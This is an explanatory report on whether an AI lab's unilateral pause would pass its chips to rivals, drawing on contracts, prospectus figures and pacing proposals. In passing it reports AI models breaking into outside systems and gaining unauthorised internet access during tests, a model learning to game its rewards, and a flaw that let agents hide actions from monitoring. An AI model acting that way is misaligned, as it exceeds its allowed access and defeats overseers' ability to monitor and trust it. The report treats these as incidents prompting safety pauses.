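# Whether rivals would get the computing capacity of an AI lab that pauses

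## What happens to a lab's computing capacity when it pauses?

AI developers train and run their models on specialised chips, which sit in data centres by the hundred thousand. Some of the leading developers, or labs, own their chips, while others rent them from providers such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and SpaceX. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) places these providers between hardware makers and model developers, and notes that one company often fills several roles. Google, for example, develops its own models and also rents chips to competing labs.

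In a unilateral pause, one lab stops some or all work on more capable models, usually out of concern for safety, while its competitors continue. Other labs want the chips it no longer needs, and if its providers rent them to a competitor, the pause could speed up the rest of the field. Nobody has yet shown that this has happened. The pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2026 were partial, and the public evidence on who holds which chips is incomplete. Cen and colleagues, whose dataset draws on more than 13,000 documents, warn that public documents omit private deals.

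### How much computing a pause frees

How much computing capacity a pause frees depends on what the lab stops. It can call off a single training run. It can stop all of its capabilities research, which covers the training runs, experiments and internal model use that aim to make models more capable, and keep selling access to its existing models. Or it can stop the research and withdraw the products as well.

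Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published the most useful figures, in the prospectus for its planned share sale. It spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware, in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, calculated that at most 27 percent of this went to serving paying customers and at least 66 percent to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. Free access to Claude accounts for the small remainder. A year earlier, the share for training, research and internal use was a little over half.

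A pause of all capabilities research at Anthropic could free up to about two-thirds of its computing. The actual share would probably be lower, because that two-thirds includes safety research and staff's everyday work with Claude, and a pausing lab would want to continue both. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026, according to Fortune, as cited in UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*. Two-thirds of that is about $3.7 billion a quarter.

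Anthropic describes its chips as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it divides them or what share a single training run uses. One run must use less than two-thirds of them, and probably much less, since experiments and smaller runs draw on the same pool. Because the chips are shared, the next project in the queue can use any that a cancelled run frees up.

Withdrawing the lab's products would free nearly all of its computing capacity, but its customers would move to rival labs. Those labs would need more chips to serve them, so much of the freed capacity would probably go into running models rather than improving them.

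### Owning, leasing and renting

The simplest way to hold computing capacity is to buy the chips, and often the building that houses them. SpaceX, whose AI unit develops the Grok models, owns the Nvidia chips it uses and rents out.

A lab can also lease a site or the equipment in it. Under Anthropic's "Anthropic Direct" plan, partners supply the land and power for a data centre and run it day to day, while Anthropic leases the computing capacity. Anthropic also has five-year equipment leases with Broadcom for Google-designed chips, worth about $161.2 billion in rent. Neither party can cancel these leases except on a default, as CNA reported in *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*.

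A dedicated cluster is a block of machines that a provider owns and reserves for one customer. The contract is often take-or-pay, meaning the customer pays for the reserved capacity whether or not it uses it. Anthropic's agreement with the infrastructure company Nscale, for up to $44.6 billion of a named Nvidia system, is close to this pattern. Anthropic pays as Nscale delivers the machines and can leave only in limited cases, such as missed deliveries. Its agreement with SpaceX is easier to leave, because either side can end it on 90 days' notice once initial periods run out in January and March 2027. The first part of that agreement covered more than 300 megawatts and roughly 220,000 Nvidia chips at the Colossus 1 data centre, according to IDC's *Anthropic, SpaceXAI, and the New Compute Race in AI* (2026).

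A lab can also make a general spending commitment, promising a provider a sum of money over some years. Anthropic has promised Amazon at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036. It has a similar agreement with Google, and must pay Google the difference if it spends less than the minimum. A single deal can combine a spending commitment with other forms of agreement. Anthropic announced that its Amazon deal also secures up to 5 gigawatts of new capacity.

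Who controls the machines when a lab pauses depends on how the lab obtained its computing capacity. If it owns or leases the equipment, others can use it only if the lab lets them. If the lab has only committed to spend a certain amount with a provider, the provider controls the chips, and they sit idle when the lab sends them no work. Whether the provider may then use them for another customer depends on its contract with the lab.

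Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) reports that Anthropic has $895.4 billion in contracts and leases, citing the company's amended prospectus of 2 November. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts the total at $900.9 billion. About $213.8 billion of the lower total is subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing and regulatory approval, so roughly three-quarters is firm.

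The figures for OpenAI are older and less official. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites a financial statement for 2025 that the journalist Ed Zitron made public and the Financial Times verified. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs that year went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing, though some of that money may have paid for other things.

| Developer | Mainly owns or rents | Current indication |
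|---|---|---|
| Google | Owns | Rents capacity to Anthropic for at least $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Meta | Owns | Builds data centres chiefly for its own use |
| SpaceX's AI unit | Owns | Rents capacity to Anthropic for up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 |
| OpenAI | Rents | Paid Microsoft close to half of its $34 billion in costs in 2025 |
| Anthropic | Rents, with a growing share of leased equipment | $895.4 billion in contracts and leases |

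The worry about providers therefore applies mainly to OpenAI and Anthropic. If Google, Meta or SpaceX paused, each would decide what to do with the chips it owns, and could plausibly rent them to a competitor. SpaceX stated in its prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026) that it was training its Grok 5 model at the Colossus II data centre while giving Anthropic access to capacity at both Colossus sites.

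### Where the capacity can go

When a lab pauses, the chips it stops using can sit idle while it keeps paying for them. The lab can also use them for something else, such as safety research or inference (running finished models, mostly to serve customers), or sublet them to a tenant it finds. Or the provider can re-let them, which means renting a new customer the capacity the lab had reserved.

A rival can get the chips directly only if the pausing lab sublets them or the provider re-lets them. A lab that sublets can choose its tenant, and one that paused for safety would presumably not choose a competitor. If the provider re-lets the chips, the provider makes that choice.

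Rivals could also gain computing capacity indirectly, without getting any of the paused lab's own chips. Anthropic says customer demand exceeds its computing capacity, and Infobae reports that when demand outgrew its contracts, it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at a much higher price than it pays under its long-term contracts. If Anthropic paused research and used its research chips to serve customers, it would have less reason to buy short-term capacity. The sellers would then look for other buyers, some of which might be rival labs.

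Only about $69.8 billion of the $895.4 billion in Anthropic's contracts falls due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026, and close to half of the total falls due after 2030. A lab that paused for a few weeks would only have to decide what to do with the machines already running, but a lab that paused for two years would also have to decide what to do about the machines still on order. Anthropic also expects to receive $125 billion to $150 billion worth of Google chips between 2028 and 2031, which the $895.4 billion doesn't include. If Anthropic no longer wanted them, Google could sell the capacity to another lab or keep it.

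### The argument in steps

The argument that a unilateral pause helps rivals concerns released capacity, which is the part of a pausing lab's contracted capacity that the lab stops using and someone else can then use.

1. The pausing lab releases capacity.
2. The provider may re-let that capacity.
3. A rival lab rents it, and so ends up with more capacity than it would otherwise have had.
4. The rival uses the extra capacity for capabilities research.

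Conclusion: the pause speeds up the rival's work on more capable models.

Premise 3 needs its second half. A rival that takes over a pausing lab's cluster instead of a similar one down the road has gained nothing, except perhaps a better price. The leakage rate measures the real gain: it is the share of released capacity that ends up as additional capacity for rival labs. The whole argument then reduces to a product,

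$$G = C \times r \times \ell \times q,$$

where $G$ is the extra research capacity that rivals gain, $C$ is the pausing lab's contracted capacity, $r$ is the fraction it releases, $\ell$ is the leakage rate, and $q$ is the fraction of the additional capacity that rivals spend on capabilities research.

Suppose a lab has 100 units of computing capacity and stops all the work that uses two-thirds of them, about 66 units. It keeps half of these for customers and safety work and releases the other 33. Half of the released units become additional capacity for rivals, who use two-thirds of it for research and the rest for customers, as Anthropic does. Rivals gain about 11 units of research capacity, while the pausing lab has taken 66 out of use for research. Only the two-thirds comes from Anthropic's accounts, and the halves are guesses. But because the fractions multiply, middling values at every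 step are enough to shrink the rivals' gain a good deal, even if no premise fails outright.

A rival may not have to rent the computing capacity a paused lab gives up, because the provider may be the rival. CNA reports that Anthropic lists as a risk its dependence on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply its computing and also develop competing models. Google could use returned chips for its own models without signing a contract with anyone.

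Differences between chips complicate premise 4. Colossus 1 held several generations of Nvidia chips, and Tom's Hardware reports that this mixture made it inefficient for training, which requires the machines to stay closely synchronised. Inference needs less synchronisation, so the site suited Anthropic's customer traffic. IDC describes the deal as covering training too, so the handicap may be only partial. Even a rival that can use a cluster only for inference may gain research capacity, by moving customer traffic onto it and freeing its better machines for training.

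### What Anthropic has promised about pausing

The question matters in practice because Anthropic, one of the leading labs, has changed its promises with unilateral pauses in mind. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that in the first version, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

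Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, makes delay depend on what competitors do. Anthropic promises to delay as needed, until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk, if it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model (roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress) and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one. That promise holds only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic also promises to delay if every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case and Anthropic's safeguards fall short of theirs. It makes no promise for the case where it has no significant lead and some of its competitors are careless, which is where a unilateral pause would be most contentious.

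The stated reason is that if one developer paused while others pressed on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". In a TIME interview quoted by Semafor, an Anthropic executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, keeps the clause about a significant lead but now adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. The addition expresses an attitude and commits Anthropic to very little. The commentator Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow frontier AI development on its own.

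Marina Favaro and Jack Clark discussed the same problem in *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic essay on AI systems that design their successors. They write that a pause by one lab "is achievable immediately, but accomplishes much less" than a joint pause, because it would change who the front-runner is without starting the wider deliberation they want. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

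In these passages, rivals gain because they keep working while one lab pauses. Neither the policy nor the essay, in arguing against pausing alone, discusses the possibility that rivals might also get the pausing lab's chips. But in the essay's scenario of fully automated AI research, progress depends almost entirely on how much computing capacity is available and how efficiently the AI systems use it. A lab that paused under those conditions and let its chips go would give its rivals the main input to further progress, as well as the lead.

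## Would a pausing lab give up its capacity at all?

A lab that stops training can keep its chips. It usually continues to pay for them, it has other work for them, and it will want them again when the pause ends. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentions handing back any chips in its accounts of the partial pauses of 2026.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's first pause followed an internal test in July in which several of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), the company first stopped every run in its research clusters where a frontier model could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a more limited way of running code "fairly quickly" and then cleared the other workloads one at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning,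 in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. On 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many workloads involving Astra, then an unreleased model, were waiting for stricter security.

OpenAI said the pause "did not halt all research". The company continued smaller training runs and evaluations, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that other research and work on customer products also continued.

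OpenAI did not disclose how many chips stood idle, but it described work that could have used some of them. It moved safety and alignment research into its newly secured environments before everything else, and it set up monitoring that needs about 20 percent as much computing as the model activity it covers. *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs* (Deutscher, 2026) suggests this overhead could eventually push OpenAI to raise prices. Since the monitoring continues after training restarts, a lab can need more chips after a safety pause than it had before. Investigating the break-in took far less computing, probably $4 million to $15 million worth, according to experts who spoke to Fortune.

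The September pause was broader and shorter. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after it stopped, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It announced this only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In the meantime it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, so it used at least some of its computing capacity for security tests. Again it gave no figure for idle chips.

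In September OpenAI also stopped accepting new sign-ups for ChatGPT Pro, a premium subscription, because demand for Astra strained its capacity. This suggests that OpenAI could have served customers with any chips its researchers didn't need, although it has not reported moving any from research to customer use.

Anthropic paused some of its work after disclosing on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026), the company stopped outside organisations' cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models, briefly stopped its own tests, and took its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) out of use for several weeks. By 31 August the security tests and most of the reinforcement learning were running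 again, but some environments still awaited a manual review or better monitoring.

Anthropic's account doesn't cover what happened to the chips either. According to the commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, stopping the training environments was plausibly much more expensive than stopping the tests. Both companies kept releasing products. Anthropic released its Fable 5.1 model around the time it disclosed the pause, probably because it had finished training the model well before.

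Safety measures can also use up computing. In February, Anthropic threw away three days of training on its Mythos Preview model and resumed from an earlier point, after finding that the model had learned to game its rewards.

These episodes are weak evidence about a pause of a year or more. Both labs expected to restart within weeks, so they had no reason to give up clusters they would soon need. The pauses were also too short for most contracts to matter. Even the 90-day notice period in Anthropic's deal with SpaceX is longer than any of them. Each lab stopped only part of its work, so other projects could use many of the chips. And customers had no time to leave for rivals with better models, which is the main way a long pause would hurt a lab's finances.

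### What a lab could do with its chips in a longer pause

A pausing lab could keep paying for its chips and leave them idle, which would keep them from rivals and let the lab restart quickly. It would owe the money for much of its capacity anyway. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites a Reuters report on an earlier draft of Anthropic's prospectus, in which about 80 percent of $518 billion in planned spending was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

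A lab that leaves its chips idle gives up the income they could earn, which could exceed the rent it pays for them because short-term capacity is expensive. The lab therefore has a constant incentive to lease out any idle cluster, and that incentive grows as the pause continues. Idle chips also make the pause easy to reverse, which suits the lab but gives outsiders less reason to rely on the pause.

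Serving more customers is the most profitable alternative. Tom's Hardware calculated from the prospectus that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026 serving customers who paid it $16.3 billion. Anthropic also had more demand than it could meet, so the first chips moved from research to serving customers would probably earn far more than they cost.

The returns would shrink once the lab had served the customers who are waiting, because it would then have to attract new ones, probably by cutting prices. OpenAI told investors that price cuts on its cheaper models had raised usage, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites estimates that the short-run price elasticity of demand for language models is just above one, so a 10 percent price cut brings slightly more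 than 10 percent more usage. The lab would use more of its chips but earn hardly any more revenue, though customers may respond more strongly over a longer period.

If rivals release better models, a paused lab may also struggle to keep its customers, let alone attract enough new ones to fill its research clusters. If it does win customers from a rival, the rival can move the chips that served them to research. But the rival also loses those customers' revenue, so the switch could help or hurt its research overall.

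Safety research fits the purpose of the pause best, but the lab would pay full rent on its chips and earn no revenue from them. It would also struggle to find enough safety work to do. Gan cites an Anthropic figure that safety work took about 6 percent of the company's research computing in one week of 2026. To fill all of its research chips, Anthropic would have to expand that work about sixteenfold, and it would run short of researchers and good experiments long before it ran short of chips. Some safety research also makes models more capable, so a lab could end up continuing part of the work it had promised to stop.

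Lending capacity to outside safety researchers would bring in more people and ideas. Outsiders have found things that labs missed. The Straits Times reports that the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The lab would still pay rent on the capacity, and it would need staff to support the researchers.

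Lending capacity to outside researchers would create a security risk, because many of them would want the lab's strongest models as well as its chips. Anthropic's July incidents happened in an outside organisation's test environment, where someone had mistakenly left internet access open. Anthropic now asks its outside testers to seal off their environments, check them before each evaluation and monitor every run. If it lent out its capacity, it would have to hold many more groups to those rules. Lending would also probably absorb only a small part of a frontier lab's capacity, because few outside groups could use a cluster of tens of thousands of chips.

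Finally, the lab could sublet its chips and restrict what the tenant does with them. For example, it might rent a cluster to a drug company on condition that nobody trains a general-purpose AI model there. This could recover most of the lab's own rent, but the lab would need a way to enforce the condition. Gan notes that cloud providers can see whether a customer is training or running a model, but that it is harder to tell safety research from capabilities research. A ban on all large training runs would therefore be easier to enforce than a rule that allows only safety research.

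Subletting can help rivals even if the tenant keeps every promise, because rivals can rent the cluster the tenant would otherwise have used. It helps them least when the tenant could not otherwise have afforded the capacity. Subletting also makes the pause harder to end, because the lab can't use the chips again until the sublease runs out.

A lab would probably combine these options, first moving chips to waiting customers and existing safety projects, because both can use them immediately and the customers pay. Deciding what to do with any remaining capacity would be harder.

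### Letting outsiders check where the computing goes

Competitors and regulators can't see which of these options a lab has chosen. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, made a related complaint about the summer pauses, calling for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

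*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a four-step process in which labs move computing away from capabilities research and an independent auditor verifies the change. Larsen and Dean, who wrote the paper for the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, call the resulting reports Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures.

1. **Logging.** The lab records every job on its chips in a database, with the chip-hours used, the type of chip and the person or account responsible. Depending on the job, it also records the model, the data, and whether the output feeds into training.
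2. **Classification.** The lab converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100. AI systems and human reviewers then sort the jobs into capabilities work and other work. Anything that makes models more capable counts as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. The lab also estimates how much of its capacity is idle, including spare machines and new racks that it has not started using.
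3. **Disclosure.** The lab publishes the results, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods and an estimated error rate. It also describes a random sample of projects, perhaps 30, that it classed as something other than capabilities work.
4. **Audit.** An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

The proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026), *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, adds that labs should publish through a channel where false reports carry penalties. It suggests starting with the safety framework that California's SB 53 law requires and later moving to financial disclosures, where misreporting carries real liability.

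Larsen and Dean illustrate the proposal with a made-up lab, before and after it shifts computing away from capabilities research.

| Use of computing | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Monitoring for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The website also gives totals for capabilities of 66 percent before and 20 percent after, which seem to include customer traffic that the lab later trains on.

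Under the proposal, all the computing that leaves capabilities research goes to other work inside the lab, most of it to customers. The idle share stays the same, so the lab releases nothing to rivals. This is the proposal's most attractive feature for a lab that worries about helping competitors. Keeping the computing in the lab this way depends on customers using about 2.7 times as much of it as before.

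The example reports shares of the lab's computing, not the total, so it would not by itself show whether the lab had given up chips. A lab that handed back half its chips could publish the same percentages afterwards. To show that it had kept its capacity, the lab would also have to disclose its total chip-hours, which the logging step would already have recorded.

Cheating is a bigger problem. Dean and Larsen concede that the basic method is too weak to verify a slowdown if a company is determined to evade it. A lab could, for instance, do capabilities research on computing capacity outside the audited pool, or label that research as something else. They argue that extra measures could hold the error to about 6 percent even if a lab tried to cheat. That would be small next to a 45-percentage-point fall in capabilities research, but no lab has yet tried the system.

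Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by about a year. They consider a year too short to make the transition safe, and want governments to use it to set up a more durable arrangement. If a lab paused alone, verified disclosures would give competitors a reason to believe it, and they might then pause too.

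### Should customers or research give up the computing?

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has modelled how a lab should divide its computing when it wants to do more safety research. The lab can take the extra computing from serving customers or from capabilities research, and Gan compares what it would lose in each case.

The model's single lab starts with 50 percent of its computing in capabilities research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent serving customers. Its total computing doubles every six months. At full speed, the lab takes 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts. A regulator chooses the split to minimise the chance of losing control of the AI. The regulator may take away at most 11.5 percent of the services that customers would have received over those 18 months, and may delay any stage of progress by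 at most 12 months. The 12-month limit represents a rival about a year behind.

The pace of progress depends on the square root of the computing in capabilities research:

$$\text{pace} = \phi(F)\sqrt{xK},$$

where $F$ is how capable the lab's models are, $x$ is the share of computing in capabilities research, $K$ is the lab's total computing and $\phi(F)$ captures how much a better model speeds up research. If the lab halves $x$, its pace falls to about 71 percent of what it would have been. It finishes in month 22 instead of month 18, a delay of only about four months, because its total computing keeps growing in the meantime.

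The danger at any moment is

$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\dot F\right]e^{-S}.$$

Here $h(F)$ is the risk from each month spent at a given level of capability, $k(F)$ is the risk from each step up, $\dot F$ is the pace of progress, and $S$ is the stock of safety knowledge, which scales down all later risk. Slowing research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level, but it also adds risk by increasing the number of months spent at each level.

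If the lab takes the computing from customers, the pace of research doesn't change. Within the regulator's limit, the lab can raise safety research from 5 to 14.8 percent of its computing, which cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 57.7 percent. If it does much more of the safety work early, when there is the most risk left for the knowledge to protect against, the chance falls to 51 percent. Letting the regulator cut capabilities research as well lowers the chance by less than one further percentage point.

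At the end of the 18 months, the lab no longer needs its research chips and can turn them over to customers. Taking the computing from capabilities research delays this, so the better source depends on how many of those chips customers could use. If customers could use all of them, taking computing from customers reduces risk more for each unit of service lost (0.084 against 0.062). If they could use none, the delay matters little, and cutting research does better (0.111). Taking computing from customers becomes the better choice when they can use more than about 63.5 percent of the lab's computing.

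The answer also depends on how much of its computing the lab puts into research. If research takes more than about 64 percent, cutting it is the cheaper choice however many chips customers can use. Gan counts all of Anthropic's computing spending except service to paying customers as research. That comes to at least 73 percent, so Gan concludes that Anthropic's extra safety computing should come from research. Gan acknowledges that Anthropic's true research share could be below 64 percent, and cites an estimate of about half for OpenAI in 2025.

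For a lab that has already paused, the model's assumption about safety research matters more. Gan assumes that half of safety learning needs no dedicated computing, and that the other half grows with the square root of the computing spent on it:

$$y(s) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{s}{0.05}},$$

where $s$ is the share of computing in safety research and $y$ is the speed of learning relative to the starting point. Suppose the lab stops all capabilities research and gives the whole 50 percent to safety. Safety research then has 55 percent of the computing, eleven times as much as before, and learning goes only about 2.2 times as fast. That is still a real gain, and perhaps reason enough to keep the chips. But most of it comes from the first part of the increase, so a lab short of money could release a good deal of capacity and lose relatively little safety research.

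Gan chose this formula for illustration, and no experiment supports it. The 75 percent risk comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, though the choice between customers and research stays the same when Gan starts from 25 percent. A larger limitation for studying a pausing lab is that the model takes total computing as given. The lab never hands chips back, and the rival appears only as a deadline. The model can therefore show how much keeping capacity helps safety, but not how much a competitor would gain if the lab released it.

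### How long could a lab afford to hold on?

One large rental of AI chips reportedly costs $920 million a month. At that price, a lab that left its rented chips idle for three months would waste $2.76 billion.

Anthropic could easily afford three idle months. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026), so the idle months would cost about 16 percent of that quarter's revenue, or about 2 percent of the $131 billion in cash that Zvi counts in the prospectus. Anthropic also expected about $104.8 billion after fees from its share sale and a related private placement, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). The same three months would cost OpenAI about 22 percent of a quarter's revenue, based on its annualised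 revenue, which The Paypers puts at $50 billion.

Pausing all capabilities research would idle far more than one cluster. Khaleej Times reports that Anthropic incurred "an additional $5 billion" in computing costs in the third quarter and earned less revenue per dollar of computing. Together, these two facts imply that its quarterly computing costs rose by $5 billion, to about $10.6 billion. If two-thirds of that still went to research and internal use, as it did earlier in the year, keeping all the chips used for that work idle would cost about $7 billion a quarter.

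But Anthropic was already paying that $7 billion. According to Zvi, citing Bloomberg, it still made an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent in the third quarter. If it had stopped all research and left its research chips idle, its costs would have been roughly the same, and customers would have kept paying for its existing models. A lab in this position could keep its capacity for a quarter or two without borrowing or using its savings.

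Anthropic could afford to keep its computing capacity during a year-long pause. Its revenue, running at $81 billion a year at the end of October, would cover the roughly $70 billion of commitments due in the twelve months after 30 September, and it could pay salaries and other costs from its cash if it had to. Shareholders might object, but they couldn't easily force a change, because the founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*.

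Keeping the capacity would be much harder in the second year of a pause. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the capacity is delivered. If two-thirds of that capacity sat idle, the lab would be spending about $69 billion a year on unused chips, or roughly 85 percent of its current annual revenue. That revenue would probably fall, too. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) argues that the company needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup its commitments. Zvi reads the prospectus as warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own research. A lab that stopped improving its models would keep receiving new chips every month while the business paying for them weakened.

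Anthropic has enough cash to cover the gap for a while, so how long it kept capacity idle would depend more on its willingness than on its solvency. A lab could plausibly keep a single large cluster idle for years, at about $11 billion a year. Keeping all of its research capacity idle becomes implausible sometime in the second year, or sooner for a lab with less cash or slower sales. A pausing lab would probably first try to cancel or postpone machines that had not yet arrived, since it could do that and still be able to restart.

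## Do the contracts let a provider re-let the capacity?

A provider usually can't re-let a dedicated cluster while the lab keeps paying for it, but it can once the lab leaves or defaults. Under a general spending commitment, the provider can usually rent out whatever the lab stops using, because it may not have promised the lab any particular machines.

| What the lab does | Who decides the next use | Who receives any new rent |
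|---|---|---|
| Pays for a dedicated cluster, busy or idle | The lab | Nobody, since there is no new tenant |
| Uses less under a general spending commitment | The provider | The provider, which may also collect the lab's shortfall |
| Persuades the provider to release it | The provider | The provider |
| Sublets or assigns the contract | The lab, usually with the provider's consent | The lab if it sublets, the provider if it assigns |
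| Stops paying | The provider, after it ends the contract | The provider, which may have to subtract it from the lab's debt |

CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, signed in May 2025, shows how these rules work for dedicated machines. *OpenAI expands CoreWeave tie-up with new $4 billion cloud deal* (Ludlow, 2025) reports that the deal was worth up to $4 billion through 2029. CoreWeave redacted several important terms from the public copy, including how long OpenAI has to fix a missed payment and what it owes after a default. The order forms, which set out the machines and prices, are not public either. They override the main agreement where the two conflict, so they could change any of the terms below.

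### Paying for chips the lab doesn't use

The agreement gives OpenAI "exclusive use" of the machines it reserves. CoreWeave can suspend the service only for unpaid bills, certain legal or regulatory demands, agreed maintenance, or events outside its control. Low use is not a ground for suspension. CoreWeave may collect statistics on OpenAI's use of the machines, so it would know if they stood idle, but no public term lets it lend idle machines to someone else.

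If OpenAI paused and kept paying, it would therefore keep control of these machines. CoreWeave got the "vast majority" of its revenue from multi-year take-or-pay contracts of this kind as of the end of 2024, according to a company filing on the data service Intrinio.

Anthropic's equipment leases with Broadcom should have the same effect. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that loans from Broadcom cover the rent, and that the 9 percent interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash. Anthropic could keep those chips idle for a while without spending much cash, but its debt would grow.

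Mint's *Explained* reports that Anthropic's general spending commitment to Amazon requires it to pay any shortfall below the $110 billion minimum and lets it cancel only if Amazon commits a material breach. Under a pure spending commitment, Amazon could rent the unused machines to another customer and still collect the shortfall from Anthropic, unless the contract required it to credit Anthropic for the rent.

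The long deadline makes a temporary pause cheaper. The commitment averages $11 billion a year over ten years. If the minimum applies only to the total, Anthropic could spend nothing for a year and catch up by spending about $12.2 billion in each of the other nine. Amazon would receive no money from Anthropic during the pause, so it would have a strong reason to find another customer for the machines.

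In practice, the two kinds of contract can be hard to tell apart. Mint notes that Amazon's Rainier data-centre campus is dedicated to training and running Anthropic's models. Amazon can't re-let the campus while Anthropic pays if the contract reserves it for Anthropic, but it can put the campus to other uses if dedicating it was only Amazon's choice.

Anthropic's contracts with Google and Microsoft are also mostly non-cancellable, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). But Anthropic pays only as the providers deliver the capacity, according to Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026). A pausing lab might therefore ask for later delivery. If the provider agreed, it could rent the new machines to others until the lab wanted them.

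### Leaving early

The public text of the CoreWeave agreement gives OpenAI no right to leave because it no longer needs the machines. Either side can end the agreement if the other becomes insolvent, or commits a material breach and fails to fix it in time. A pausing lab without those grounds would have to ask CoreWeave to release it, and CoreWeave could demand a fee. Once it had released the lab, CoreWeave would choose the next customer and keep that customer's payments.

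CoreWeave's lenders might want a say too. A financing document on Boardroom Alpha shows that CoreWeave assigned part of an earlier OpenAI agreement to one of the borrowers in a loan. Lenders who rely on OpenAI's payments would probably resist losing them unless a reliable new tenant had already signed. Anthropic's landlords face a similar constraint. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) explains that Anthropic's promise to pay allows other companies to finance its data centres.

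SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic are much easier to end, because either side can use the 90-day exit without showing a breach. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculate in *Anthropic, Amended* that the first contract could end by early April 2027 and the second by the end of May. Infobae's rough estimates are about a month later. Once all the capacity is delivered, Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month under the two contracts, so a lab in its position that paused could shed an expense of that size within months, and SpaceX would then decide who got the machines.

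SpaceX could also end the contracts even if Anthropic wanted to keep them. In November, an unconfirmed summary of a meeting with analysts claimed that the deal would not continue past mid-2027. Infobae reports that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, replied that the company would be willing to take the capacity back, though he expected the opposite. Neither side is known to have given notice, but a lab with this kind of contract can't be sure of keeping its chips through a long pause, even if it pays every bill.

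SpaceX disclosed the exit clause in May, in the prospectus passage that Willison quotes. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), SpaceX also used the clause to justify leaving the agreements out of its public filings. Anthropic's prospectus later disclosed the initial periods during which neither side can give notice. Google, which rents about 110,000 Nvidia chips from SpaceX, has similar terms, quoted in *SpaceX* by the newsletter robonomics. Either side can end that agreement on 90 days' notice after 31 December 2026.

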